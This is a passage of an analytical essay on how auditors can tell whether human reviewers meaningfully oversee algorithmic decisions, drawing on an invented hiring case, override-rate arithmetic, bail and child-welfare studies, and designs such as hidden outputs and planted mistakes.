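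The condition that the process be the person's own rules out manipulation, indoctrination and strong nudging. It also means that the random overrider can't blame the generator, even though she isn't responsive to the applications. Someone who knowingly settles an important question by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on chance, and must accept that other people will hold her accountable for the result.

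Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend these ideas from a single person's mind to people acting through machines. They developed their account for autonomous weapons but intend it to apply to automated decisions generally. Their *tracking* condition requires a decision-making system, including its human operators, to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. They borrow the term from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if her belief tracks the truth, meaning that she is right and would have believed otherwise if the facts had been different.

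One of their examples shows why a record of correct outputs is not enough. A program learned to sort photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake by looking for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A hiring tool could likewise be right about 100 applicants by, for example, rejecting CVs in an old file format that only unqualified people in that batch used. The careful agreer would keep a good applicant who used the old format, so the process as a whole still tracks qualifications with her in it, whereas with the rubber stamp it tracks file formats.

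However, the tracking condition applies to the whole system rather than to the reviewer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system may meet it by responding to the reasons of its designers or of lawmakers, even if it doesn't always respond to those of the person operating it. A tool that assesses qualifications well could therefore meet the condition with a reviewer who approves everything without checking it, or with no reviewer at all, so meeting the condition can't show whether a human took part in a particular decision.

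Their second condition, *tracing*, is that someone can trace the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and use. Their example is pilots, who normally defer to an automatic collision-avoidance system in an emergency because there is no time to do anything else. A pilot who failed to check beforehand that the system would let him do what he ought to do may be responsible for a crash that he could no longer prevent. In the same way, the deferring expert's responsibility for a wrong rejection goes back to her decision to defer. She has a good defence if she tested the tool properly and kept testing it, but not if she relied on the vendor's brochure.

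### When is an output wrong?

Responsiveness makes sense only if there is a standard for when an output is wrong, and discretionary decisions may not have one.

Suppose an auditor sorts the 800 rejections. In 500 of them, the applicant plainly lacks something the job requires, such as a driving licence. In 40, the applicant plainly meets every requirement, but the tool misread the file. The other 260 are matters of judgement, where the applicant has some relevant experience, a decent covering letter and an unexplained employment gap. Two careful managers might disagree about 60 of those 260 without either making a mistake.

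Responsiveness has a clear meaning for the 40, and a reviewer who wouldn't have noticed any of them fails the test. The test is much harder to apply to the 260, because an auditor has less to judge those outputs against. If he counts an output as wrong whenever he would have decided differently, he is testing whether the manager agrees with him. He could use the company's own criteria, but those are often phrases such as "good fit", which is why the decision needed judgement.

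Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the tracking condition may still disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about which reasons matter. *Reasons for meaningful human control* argues that the condition is also ambiguous about the kind of reasons a system should track. If the hiring manager sincerely believes that people with career gaps are unreliable, a process that rejects them all tracks her reasons perfectly. That does not show that it tracks *good* reasons, which is what the applicant cares about.

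A partial solution is to ask whether different facts would change the manager's decision. Would she reconsider if she learned that an applicant had spent the gap caring for a parent? Would she decide the same way if the name at the top were different? An employer can answer these questions for the 260 without knowing who deserved an interview. It still has to say which facts are relevant, but people can often agree on that even when they disagree about the result. A manager who rubber-stamps the machine's decisions fails under almost any list of relevant facts, because nothing in the file affects what she does.

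This doesn't settle how responsive a reviewer has to be. Baum and Laux point out that there is no ground truth for "safe enough" in human oversight, and the philosophical accounts don't set an exact threshold either. Fischer and Ravizza require only moderate responsiveness, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for a reasonable threshold that depends on the purpose. A manager who would have caught 30 of the 40 misread files is far better than one who always agrees with the machine, and most people would probably call her responsive. But she would still have rejected the applicants whose files were among the other ten, just as the manager who always agrees would have.

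## What can decision records and override rates show?

An auditor who visits the invented company has only its records, so he doesn't know that the tool misread 40 of the files. The records may include an *override rate*, the share of reviewed outputs that the manager reversed. They can sometimes show that a review was too superficial to count, but they are much worse at showing that a review was good.

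### What a log can contain

Suppose the company's software records five things about each application.

| Entry | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's output | Which result the tool called for | Whether the tool was right |
| When the manager opened and closed the file | The most time she can have spent reading it on screen | Whether she was reading |
| Which documents she viewed | Which evidence she never opened | Whether she took in the rest |
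| The final outcome | Whether she overrode the tool | Why she did or didn't |
| Her reasons | That she could give a reason | Whether that reason led to the decision |

The entries are more useful together. If the manager had a CV open for 90 seconds, reversed the rejection and wrote that the driving licence was on page three, she almost certainly read the CV. But a company that asks for reasons only when she reverses a rejection will have none for the 792 approvals. This policy also makes it quicker to agree with the tool than to disagree.

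The EU's AI Act requires much less than this. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications to the system, and monitor how it works in use. For most systems, including hiring tools, the article doesn't list what each entry must contain.

The EU AI Act requires logs for remote biometric identification systems to include, at a minimum, the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. It does not require the logs to record how those people checked the match.

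The Act requires the provider and the organisation that uses the system to each keep the automatically generated logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Like the Act's rules on human oversight, these duties don't apply yet.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that ordinary system logs are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI share a decision. These logs typically contain inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions and errors. The paper proposes also recording the points at which someone exercised oversight and who was responsible for the final decision, and illustrates this with an invented hiring process. This is one interpretation of Article 12, and a company could reasonably read the article's general wording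 as requiring less. Even the fuller log would leave the last column of the table mostly unanswered.

### Eight reversals in 800

The manager's override rate is 8 out of 800, or 1%. She may have caught all of the tool's wrong recommendations if there were 8, but she caught at most a tenth of them if there were 80.

| Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones she reversed | Correct ones she reversed | Share of mistakes caught | Mistakes that remain |
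|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 0% | 8 |
| 80 | 8 | 0 | 10% | 72 |
| 80 | 1 | 7 | 1.25% | 79 |

The override rate is 1% in every row. More generally, let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones she reverses and *f* the share of correct ones she reverses. Then:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The log gives the override rate, but the auditor needs *c*, the share of the tool's mistakes that the manager catches. To calculate it, he has to know the tool's error rate, *e*, and how many of the reversals were correct. If he knows only *e*, he can still set an upper limit, because *c* can't exceed the override rate divided by *e*. For example, if the tool is wrong 10% of the time, an override rate of 1% proves that the manager missed at least nine in ten of its mistakes. A low override rate is therefore good evidence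 against a reviewer if the tool is known to be bad.

To estimate the missing numbers, the auditor could have independent experts reread the 8 reversals and a random 100 of the 792 approvals. Suppose they find that 6 reversals were correct and 5 of the 100 approvals were mistakes. That suggests about 40 mistakes among all the approvals, so the manager caught roughly 6 out of 46, or 13%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 missed mistakes to about 89, which means a catch rate between 6% and 32%. The experts also have to agree on what counts as a mistake, which is hard for applications that are matters of judgement.

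Checking against later performance would avoid some of that disagreement, but the company never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. If it hires applicants whose rejections the manager reversed, it can learn whether some of those reversals were wise, but it can learn almost nothing about the rejections the manager approved.

### What override rates looked like in court

Bail decisions present the same problem, because nobody can observe whether a defendant held in jail would have misbehaved if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates this using 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between 2016 and 2020. The judges saw a tool's recommendation to release or detain each defendant and could override it for any reason. The law allowed them to consider only the risk that a defendant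 would miss court or be arrested again, so the standard for a mistake was unusually clear.

The study's method relies on the court having assigned cases to judges more or less at random. A lenient judge releases nearly all the defendants below a given risk score, so their behaviour after release shows roughly how that whole group would have behaved. The researchers extrapolated from differences between judges to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the tool alone had made the decisions and had released as many people as each judge did. Simpler methods gave them almost no information. When they assumed first that none of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, and then that all of them would have, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere between 0% and 98%.

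The judges overrode 18% of the tool's recommendations. By the study's main estimate, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The 10% who did better than the tool overrode it at a similar rate to the rest, so an auditor with only the override rates couldn't have told the best judges from the worst.

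The 18% also combines two very different rates. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, and recommendations to detain made up about 16% of cases. If the tool had recommended detention in half of all cases and judges had kept to the same two rates, their overall rate would have been 33%. An override rate can therefore rise or fall because the tool's mix of recommendations changes.

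*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, reports frequent overrides in several studies and concludes that the evidence doesn't suggest judges rely too much on these tools. That seems a fair reading of how often judges defer, but it doesn't mean their overrides help. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers with high override rates ended up with worse hires.

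### Which files produced the overrides

Suppose the manager opens only the 100 highest-scoring applications among the 800 rejections and reverses 8 of them. If 40 of the 800 rejections are wrong and the mistakes are spread evenly, only 5 are among the files she opened, so she can't catch the other 35, however well she reads. Her override rate is 8% for the files she opened, zero for the other 700 and 1% overall.

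The managers the ICO described in its recruitment findings worked much like this. The close calls are often near the cut-off, and an employer might defend the practice on that basis, but some of the worst mistakes may be among the lowest scores. If the tool fails to read an applicant's employment history, it may treat her as having none and give her a very low score. A log of opened files, broken down by score, would show whether low-scoring applicants' files were going unopened.

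Correct overrides can also come mostly from easy cases. The manager might reverse eight rejections because the software had converted each CV into a blank page. She would be right every time, but anyone who opened the files would have noticed the problem. Those reversals are weak evidence that she would catch a subtler error, such as the tool undervaluing a foreign qualification.

Sometimes the pattern of overrides suggests bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe work by Stevenson and Doleac on sentencing, in which age, marital status, employment and race all predicted departures from a tool's advice. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences, while Black defendants received longer ones. Such a pattern gives an auditor a reason to read those cases, which an overall override rate would not. It doesn't prove that race caused the departures, since the judges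 may have known things that the data omitted.

### Why the rate can change when the review doesn't

Companies sometimes retrain a tool on the decisions of the people who review its output. Suppose the manager reverses eight rejections because the tool misread foreign degrees, and the developer uses her decisions to correct the problem. In the next round she has nothing to reverse, so her override rate falls to zero even though she reads as carefully as before.

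Retraining can hide a bad reviewer just as easily. If the hurried manager approves 792 rejections unread, the developer may treat all 792 as confirmed correct, and the tool then learns to repeat its own mistakes. If the developer measures accuracy by how often reviewers agree, the tool scores 99%, whatever its true error rate. An auditor therefore needs to know which version of the tool produced each output and where any quoted error rate came from.

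Penalties for disagreement also lower the override rate, even when they aren't explicit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that overriding shouldn't harm the career of a reviewer who has a target for the number of cases handled. Such a reviewer falls behind each time she stops to write up a disagreement. Outside pressure can have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so the extra agreement doesn't seem to have improved the decisions.

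A recommendation can also protect a reviewer who follows it from blame. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared bail cases with and without explicit recommendations to the judge. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright considers this consistent with judges having less to fear from a mistake when they can share the blame with the tool. If that is right, some reviewers agree with a recommendation to protect themselves, and the log can't be used to tell their agreement from agreement on the merits.

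An organisation worried about a low override rate would make things worse by setting a minimum. Suppose the company requires the manager to reverse 2% of rejections, or 16 out of 800. If she picks them at random, she will mostly undo correct decisions, as the random overrider does, but her figures will look twice as good as before. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking correction rates, the reasons for corrections and the time spent on review, but warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight. It also recommends a qualitative review of cases, which seems right, because only someone who reads the files can tell a useful correction from a random one.

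### Time spent on each file

Review time is most useful for showing that cases were not properly read. The hurried manager approved her 800 applications in about an hour. If even a quick reading takes 20 seconds, she can have read at most 180 of them, so we can conclude that at least 620 got no proper reading without knowing what she was thinking. The plaintiffs in the Cigna litigation use similar reasoning about their insurer's doctors.

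The argument depends on the 20-second figure, which the company may dispute. A manager might need only five seconds to properly reject an applicant who lacks a required driving licence. The timestamps may also be incomplete, for example if the manager printed the files and read them on a train.

The time an honest review takes can vary widely. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decided whether to investigate reports that someone had mistreated a child. The teams discussed 207 reports for about 12 minutes each on average, with a range of one to 40 minutes. The few reports they discussed for less than five minutes were clear cases, such as families with no earlier contact with the authorities and an allegation well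 below the threshold for action, so an auditor would have been wrong to treat those short reviews as failures.

A long review proves even less. The manager may be on her phone with the file open, or she may spend ten minutes looking for reasons to agree with the tool. Review times that vary with the difficulty of the case are somewhat better evidence. A manager who spends five seconds on a missing licence and six minutes on an unexplained career gap is probably reading the files, whereas one who spends exactly two minutes on every file is more likely to be waiting out a set time.

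The Colorado transcripts also show that a log of scores and decisions can reveal little about disagreement. Teams with access to the county's risk tool were supposed to discuss each report before looking at the score. They tended to ignore scores in the middle of the range. When an extreme score contradicted them, they usually explained it away, for example by saying the tool put too much weight on a family's past. Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed after a high score, and no significant association between scores and decisions. In a log, this would look like frequent and independent overriding. The caseworkers did form their own views, but they often knew little about how the tool worked, so their explanations of why it was wrong were partly guesses. The study covers one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording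 them.

### A fault that produced wrong scores

To learn whether reviewers respond to mistakes, an auditor ideally needs a set of outputs known to be wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced such a set. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used it in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* to study how child-welfare hotline workers responded to wrong scores.

The workers decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect should be investigated. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that displays a score from 1 to 20 and predicts, among other things, whether the authorities will later remove a child from home. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the tool also labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, but a worker can still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval.

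Because of the fault, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated some scores from bad data. The researchers later recalculated the scores, so for each case they had both the score the worker saw and the score the tool would have shown had it worked properly. The difference was often small, but in some cases it was large enough to add or remove the mandatory label.

Where the tool displayed a score between 11 and 15, the workers investigated almost 60% of the cases whose risk it had underestimated and around 30% of the others. If they had simply followed the tool, they would have investigated cases with the same displayed score at the same rate, whether or not the score was right. This comparison comes close to the test of responsiveness that holds the output fixed and changes the file.

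The workers also resisted some scores that were too high. They overrode the label, by not investigating, in 34% of all cases with a mandatory label and in 43% of those that should not have had one. The 34% alone would be weak evidence of the quality of their review, but the gap between the two rates suggests that they could tell some wrong labels from right ones. Outside the highest scores, though, the study found no such clear pattern for overestimates, so the workers seem to have been better at noticing danger that the tool had missed than at dismissing danger that it had exaggerated.

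There is some evidence that their corrections were good. Among investigated cases with displayed scores from 11 to 15, the county later offered services to more than half of the families whose risk the tool had underestimated, compared with 15% of the others.

The main weakness is that the fault wasn't random. In a follow-up with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) acknowledge that it depended partly on the characteristics of the case, so the underestimated cases may have differed from the others in ways that would have led to more investigations anyway. After adjusting for the month, the worker and the type of allegation, they still find that workers were less likely to follow a wrong score. They also find a slight automation bias where declining to investigate required a supervisor's approval, which fits the idea that people disagree less when disagreeing takes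 more effort.

A "wrong" score in these studies is one that the tool miscalculated. A correctly calculated score can also be wrong about a particular child, and the workers may have been worse at noticing that. The results also don't show that anyone realised the software was faulty. A worker who heard something alarming on the phone could have ordered an investigation without giving the score much thought. Her decision would still count as responsive because it followed the facts of the case, but it depends on her having information from outside the tool.

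The Allegheny hotline workers could hear the call and look up the family's records directly, including data that the tool had misread. The county had also trained them to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that this access and training probably both helped, and wonder whether workers hired later would do as well. They also suggest that, because the screen showed only a score, adding an explanation might have either revealed the fault or discouraged workers from checking the original data. The hiring manager sees less than the hotline workers did, and if she has only ever worked with the tool, she may have had little practice judging applications without it.

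A company that discovers a fault in its own tool could repeat this comparison if it kept the outputs its reviewers saw and the data needed to recalculate them. The Allegheny data covered thousands of decisions over 17 months after the tool was introduced. An employer that deletes its logs after six months, the AI Act's minimum, may have too few wrong outputs to compare, or may discover the fault after the evidence is gone.

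## Can a controlled test measure the human's influence?

A controlled test can estimate two things that a company's records don't show: what the manager would have decided without the recommendation, and whether she would have caught a mistake. The auditor hides a recommendation or plants a wrong one, and sees what she does.

Even a controlled test can't show both outcomes for the same application. If the manager reviews a file again next month with the recommendation hidden, she may remember it or be in a more generous mood.

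Randomisation gets around this by comparing groups instead of single cases. Suppose a lender's software flips a coin for each of 800 loan applications. On heads, the loan officer sees the tool's recommendation, and on tails she doesn't. The result of the flip doesn't depend on income, debts or anything else about the applicant, so the two groups of 400 should be alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. If the officers reject 60 applicants when they see the recommendation and 40 when they don't, the best estimate is that showing it raised the rejection rate from 10% to 15%.

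### Four designs

Hiding the output at random is one of four designs an auditor might use, and each measures something different.

| Design | What the auditor does | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing or hiding the output | Lets chance decide whether the reviewer sees it | The output's average effect on her decisions | Which decisions changed |
| Recording a judgement first | Has her enter a view, then shows her the output and lets her revise | Whether she changed her mind in each case | How she decides when nobody asks for a first view |
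| Blind second review | Gives the file to someone who sees neither the output nor the first decision | How often two people disagree | How much of the disagreement comes from the output |
| Seeded cases | Plants outputs known to be wrong among the real ones | The share of planted mistakes she catches | Whether she catches real mistakes as often |

Showing or hiding the output measures the machine's influence on the human, while an outcome test checks whether the human could have changed the result. A reviewer who copies every recommendation she sees might reject the same number of people when working alone, for her own reasons. The two rejection rates would then match, even though she contributes nothing when the tool is on. Seeded cases come closest to testing responsiveness, because they show whether she changes an outcome when the output is wrong.

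The invented hiring company couldn't hide the tool's output from the manager without changing its process, because the manager only receives files the tool recommends rejecting. The company would have to mix in some of the 200 applicants the tool kept. The same problem arises if the manager records a judgement before seeing the tool's output.

An advantage of recording a judgement first is that it gives two decisions by the same person on the same case. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, used this sequence with eight sitting American judges. Each judge decided whether to release invented defendants, then saw an explanation of how the risk tool's recommendation would have changed if a defendant's history had been slightly different, and could revise the decision. The explanations did not change their decisions. The judges at first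 mistook the hypothetical histories for real ones. Once they understood that these were hypothetical, they ignored them because their job was to decide about the actual defendant.

The judges saw the tool's recommendation before their first decision, so the experiment measured the influence of the explanation and not of the recommendation. They also worked very differently from a judge with a full list of hearings, completing only 4.4 cases each on average, in interviews of about an hour, while thinking aloud for the researchers.

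A reviewer who has just typed "reject" may also stick to it to avoid looking inconsistent, and the test would then understate how much the output usually influences decisions. An auditor can check for this by asking for a first view in a random half of cases and comparing the final decisions in the two halves.

Blind second review avoids that problem, but it uses a different reviewer. Suppose a second manager, working without the tool, would keep 100 of the 800 rejected applicants. Careful managers can disagree about borderline files, so the first manager may not have deferred to the tool in all 100 cases. To find out how much disagreement is normal, the auditor needs two blind reviewers for the same sample, which doubles the reviewing work.

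### How many decisions did the output change?

In the lending example, the rejection rate rose by 5 percentage points, but the recommendation could have changed anywhere from 5% to 25% of decisions.

Suppose the officers would reject 10 of 100 typical applications without the recommendation and 15 with it. Several patterns of individual decisions fit these totals.

| Acceptances that became rejections | Rejections that became acceptances | Decisions changed |
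|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 15 | 10 | 25 |

In the last row, the recommendation led the officers to approve all 10 applicants they would have rejected unaided and to reject 15 they would have approved. These 25 changed decisions are the maximum, because there are only 10 unaided rejections to reverse and only 15 final rejections to create. More generally, if the unaided and final rejection rates add up to no more than 100%, the share of changed decisions is at least the difference between the two rates and at most their sum.

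More applications wouldn't narrow this range. They would give better estimates of the 10% and the 15%, but the same two rates would still fit every row of the table. To get a single figure of 5%, the auditor has to assume that the output never pushes an officer towards acceptance. This might be reasonable for a tool that only raises alarms, but it is doubtful for one that also marks people as safe, since an officer inclined to reject someone may relent when she sees a good score.

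The auditor can sometimes learn more by grouping cases by the tool's recommendation, as with the data from Dane County, Wisconsin.

### The Dane County trial

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial of how a risk score affects judges' decisions in real criminal cases, which the researchers believed was the first of its kind. The score was the Public Safety Assessment, which rates an arrested person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. Court staff calculated it for every case, but they gave the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation on bail and the criminal history behind them only if the case number was even. The clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, and prosecutors couldn't see which number was coming next, so they couldn't steer a case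 into either group.

The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the first analysis covered 1,891 people arrested in the first 12 months. The two groups were almost equal in size, and the judge released 705 people without a deposit in each. Imai and colleagues concluded that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. They found only suggestive evidence that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.

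The totals match because changes in opposite directions offset each other. Ben-Michael and colleagues give the counts for each recommendation, which show how often the judge imposed cash bail.

| What the tool recommended | Cash bail without the score | Cash bail with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Release without a deposit | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
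| All cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) |

The bottom row alone shows only that the score changed between 0.4% and 51% of decisions. But the judge became harsher where the tool recommended cash bail and more lenient where it didn't. These shifts involve different people, so they can't cancel out, and together they imply that the score changed at least about 5% of decisions. The upper limit stays at 51%.

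That 5% is an estimate, and the true minimum could plausibly be from 1% to 9%. The actual share is higher if the score also pushed some decisions away from its recommendation.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) later reported on the whole trial. With more data, the shifts towards the recommendations were clearer, though still modest. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% were granted release without a deposit when the score was available, compared with 58% when it wasn't. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

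In the full trial, whenever the court official could see the score, the prosecution and defence lawyers could too. A prosecutor who sees a high score may argue harder for bail. The trial therefore measured the effect of showing the score to the official and the lawyers, which may be larger or smaller than the effect of showing it to the official alone.

### Did the judge improve on the score?

A changed decision may be better or worse than the one it replaced. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the interim data to compare the judge alone, the judge with the score and the score alone. The legal scholar Talia Gillis recommends a similar approach in ECGI's *Regulating for “humans-in-the-loop”*, arguing that regulators should assess the human and the algorithm together instead of testing the algorithm by itself.

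The researchers counted two kinds of mistake: releasing someone without a deposit who then commits a crime, and demanding cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. Nobody can observe the second kind directly. But randomisation makes it possible to compare how often it happened in the two groups, in three steps:

1. The coin-flip assignment means that about the same share of people in each group would stay out of trouble if released without a deposit.
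2. The researchers can count the people whom the judge did release and who stayed out of trouble.
3. If one group has fewer of these people, the missing ones must be among those who got cash bail.

In Imai and colleagues' version of the data, 494 of 943 people (52.4%) were released without a deposit and committed no new crime when the judge did not have the score, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1%) when the judge had it. The score thus reduced unnecessary cash bail by about 0.7 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data and adjusted for case characteristics, also found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy.

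The comparison with the score alone is less direct, because the county never used the score alone to make decisions. When the judge imposed cash bail on someone who would have been released under the score alone, nobody knows how that release would have turned out, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results consistent with the data. Even so, using the score alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did, whether or not the judge saw the score.

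Which system is better overall depends on how much weight each kind of mistake gets. If one unnecessary cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as one release followed by a new crime, the judge alone did better than the score alone. At lower weights the data don't show which was better, and they didn't show the score alone doing better at any weight the researchers tried. Recommendations from Llama 3, an open language model that newer ones have since overtaken, were also less accurate than the judge's decisions.

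By contrast, most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the tool when they overrode it. The two findings are compatible because they concern different tools, judges and measures of success. Griffin and colleagues suspect that the Dane County score was bad at telling risky people from safe ones. A judge can more easily improve on a poor tool, so we can't assume the Dane County result would hold for a good one.

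Griffin and colleagues found no change in later crime, missed court dates or days in jail. In the full data, 28% of people committed a new crime when the score was available and 27% when it wasn't. They suggest this is because the score was weak and bail itself made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of people would behave differently because of bail. A human can therefore change a decision, even under a machine's influence, without much effect on public safety, though the decision still matters to the person who has to find $500.

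### A test can change how people use the tool

All of these estimates rest on the assumption that showing the score in one case doesn't affect the judge's decision in another. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, think this is unlikely. A judge who sees a score in only half of her cases may ignore it to treat everyone consistently. Or she may learn what leads to a favorable score and apply that even when she doesn't see one.

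They model three ways in which the set-up could alter the judge's tendency to follow the score. (They call this tendency "responsiveness", which is almost the opposite of what the word means elsewhere in this account.)

- **Exposure.** She follows the score more often if she sees it in more of her cases.
- **Capacity.** She follows it less often if it labels too many people high-risk.
- **Trust.** She follows it less often if she sees it make more mistakes.

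Suppose the judge follows the score more often when she sees it in more of her cases. When she and the score disagree, she follows it 20% of the time, plus 40 percentage points multiplied by the share of her cases in which she sees it. She therefore follows it 40% of the time at half exposure and 60% at full exposure. Suppose also that the score on its own would impose cash bail at a rate 10 percentage points higher than hers across all cases. The half-exposure trial would then show a rise in cash bail of 4 percentage points, but always showing the score would produce a rise of 6.

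This matters for Dane County because its trial printed the score for only half of eligible defendants in custody. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that the county would print it for all of them from 3 January 2020. The trial understated how much the score would influence decisions under that policy if the exposure model is right, and overstated it if the capacity model is right.

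Imai and colleagues tested whether one case affected another and found no statistically significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that the test shuffled the order of cases but kept the overall share with scores at half, so it couldn't have detected an effect of that share. This seems correct. But their own evidence comes from simulations that start with the Dane County data and assume that judges behave as the models predict. In some simulations, the estimated effect changed by up to ten times for non-white women but barely changed for white men. These results show how wrong a trial could be if the models hold, but not that the real judge behaved this way.

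Raji and Liu recommend randomising by decision-maker as well as by case, so that some judges see the score all the time and others rarely or never. This requires a fair number of judges, because a difference between only two might reflect their personalities. They describe the interim Dane County data as coming from a single judge, which would have ruled this design out. A company with one hiring manager could instead show her the output in some weeks and hide it in others, though what she learned in one week might still influence her in the next.

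### Planting mistakes

Seeded cases can show fairly quickly that a reviewer isn't catching anything. Suppose the hiring company takes 60 applicants whom the tool kept and independent experts consider plainly qualified, marks them "reject" and mixes them in with the 800 real rejections. The manager then approves all 60 false rejections.

If she normally caught 5% of such mistakes, her chance of missing 60 in a row would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that her catch rate is below about 5%. The exact limit is 4.9%, the value of *c* for which (1 − *c*)^60 = 0.05. For anyone who catches nothing, dividing 3 by the number of planted mistakes approximates this limit.

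| Mistakes planted | Mistakes caught | What the auditor can say with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | She catches fewer than about 14% |
| 60 | 0 | She catches fewer than about 5% |
| 60 | 45 | She catches between about 62% and 85% |
| 60 | 60 | She catches more than about 95% |

A manager who reversed every rejection would catch all 60 planted mistakes, so the auditor also has to count how many correct rejections she reverses. With both numbers, the auditor can estimate the tool's error rate. Suppose the manager catches 12 of the 60 planted mistakes, or 20%, and almost never reverses a correct rejection. If she reversed 8 of the 800 real rejections, the tool probably made about 40 mistakes among them, since 8 is 20% of 40.

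These figures hold only for mistakes like the planted ones. Sixty copies of the same error are closer to one test than to 60, because someone who knows to look for it will catch them all. If the manager misses 60 easy mistakes, that is very strong evidence that the review is ineffective, but catching them is little evidence that the manager would catch hard ones.

In autumn 2021, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict how well other people had done in a maths test, based on short profiles. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. The researchers had chosen human estimates that matched the model's almost exactly, and told the students that both sources were equally accurate on average. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, their post on Oxford Law Blogs, reports that students were less likely to adjust an estimate if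 they thought it came from an algorithm.

The students were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, the opposite of what a designer might expect from human reviewers. When they did adjust a large error, they tended to change it by less. Overall, their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate.

The students saw only a short profile, so they may have been unable to recognise a badly wrong estimate. The Allegheny hotline workers, who had other sources of information, were less likely to follow a wrong score. The ETH result is therefore a reason to plant both large and small errors in a workplace test, but it doesn't establish that professionals will do as badly. A right to override can also make people more comfortable with a tool, even if they use that right poorly. Among the students, 66% chose the algorithm over the human source when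 they had to accept its estimate unchanged, and the share was 7 points higher when they could adjust it.

This experiment is hard to compare with others because their tasks, tools and measures vary so much. For this reason, *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of more than 100 papers, called for common frameworks.

### Obstacles for an auditor

A reviewer who knows that an auditor is testing her will probably read more carefully. Nobody could have hidden the Dane County trial from the judge, who could see whether a case came with a printout. Planted mistakes are easier to conceal, but they become noticeable in large numbers. If the tool wrongly rejects 40 of 800 applicants, adding 60 planted mistakes raises the share of mistakes from 5% to nearly 12%, and a manager who notices this may start to distrust the tool. The test would then overstate how well she usually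 reviews its decisions.

Planting fewer mistakes over a longer period helps, but at one in every 200 files, the company needs 12,000 files to plant 60 mistakes. That is 15 hiring rounds the size of the one in the invented example. The company could also tell its managers that it will always plant some mistakes, without saying where. Their extra care would then be part of the normal process, so the test would measure the review that applicants actually get.

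Planted cases can harm real people. If the manager approves a planted rejection of a qualified applicant, the software has to stop the rejection letter. Invented applicants avoid this risk, but one who does well may take an interview slot from a real applicant until someone removes her. At two minutes each, 60 extra files take two hours that the manager could have spent on real ones. If the developer retrains the tool on the manager's decisions, someone must remove the planted cases first, or the tool will learn from deliberate mistakes.

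Hiding the output carries a different risk. When a hospital tests a good warning system by switching it off for half its patients, some patients in that half may miss a warning that would have helped them. The usual justification is that nobody yet knows whether the system helps, but this becomes harder to defend as evidence accumulates.

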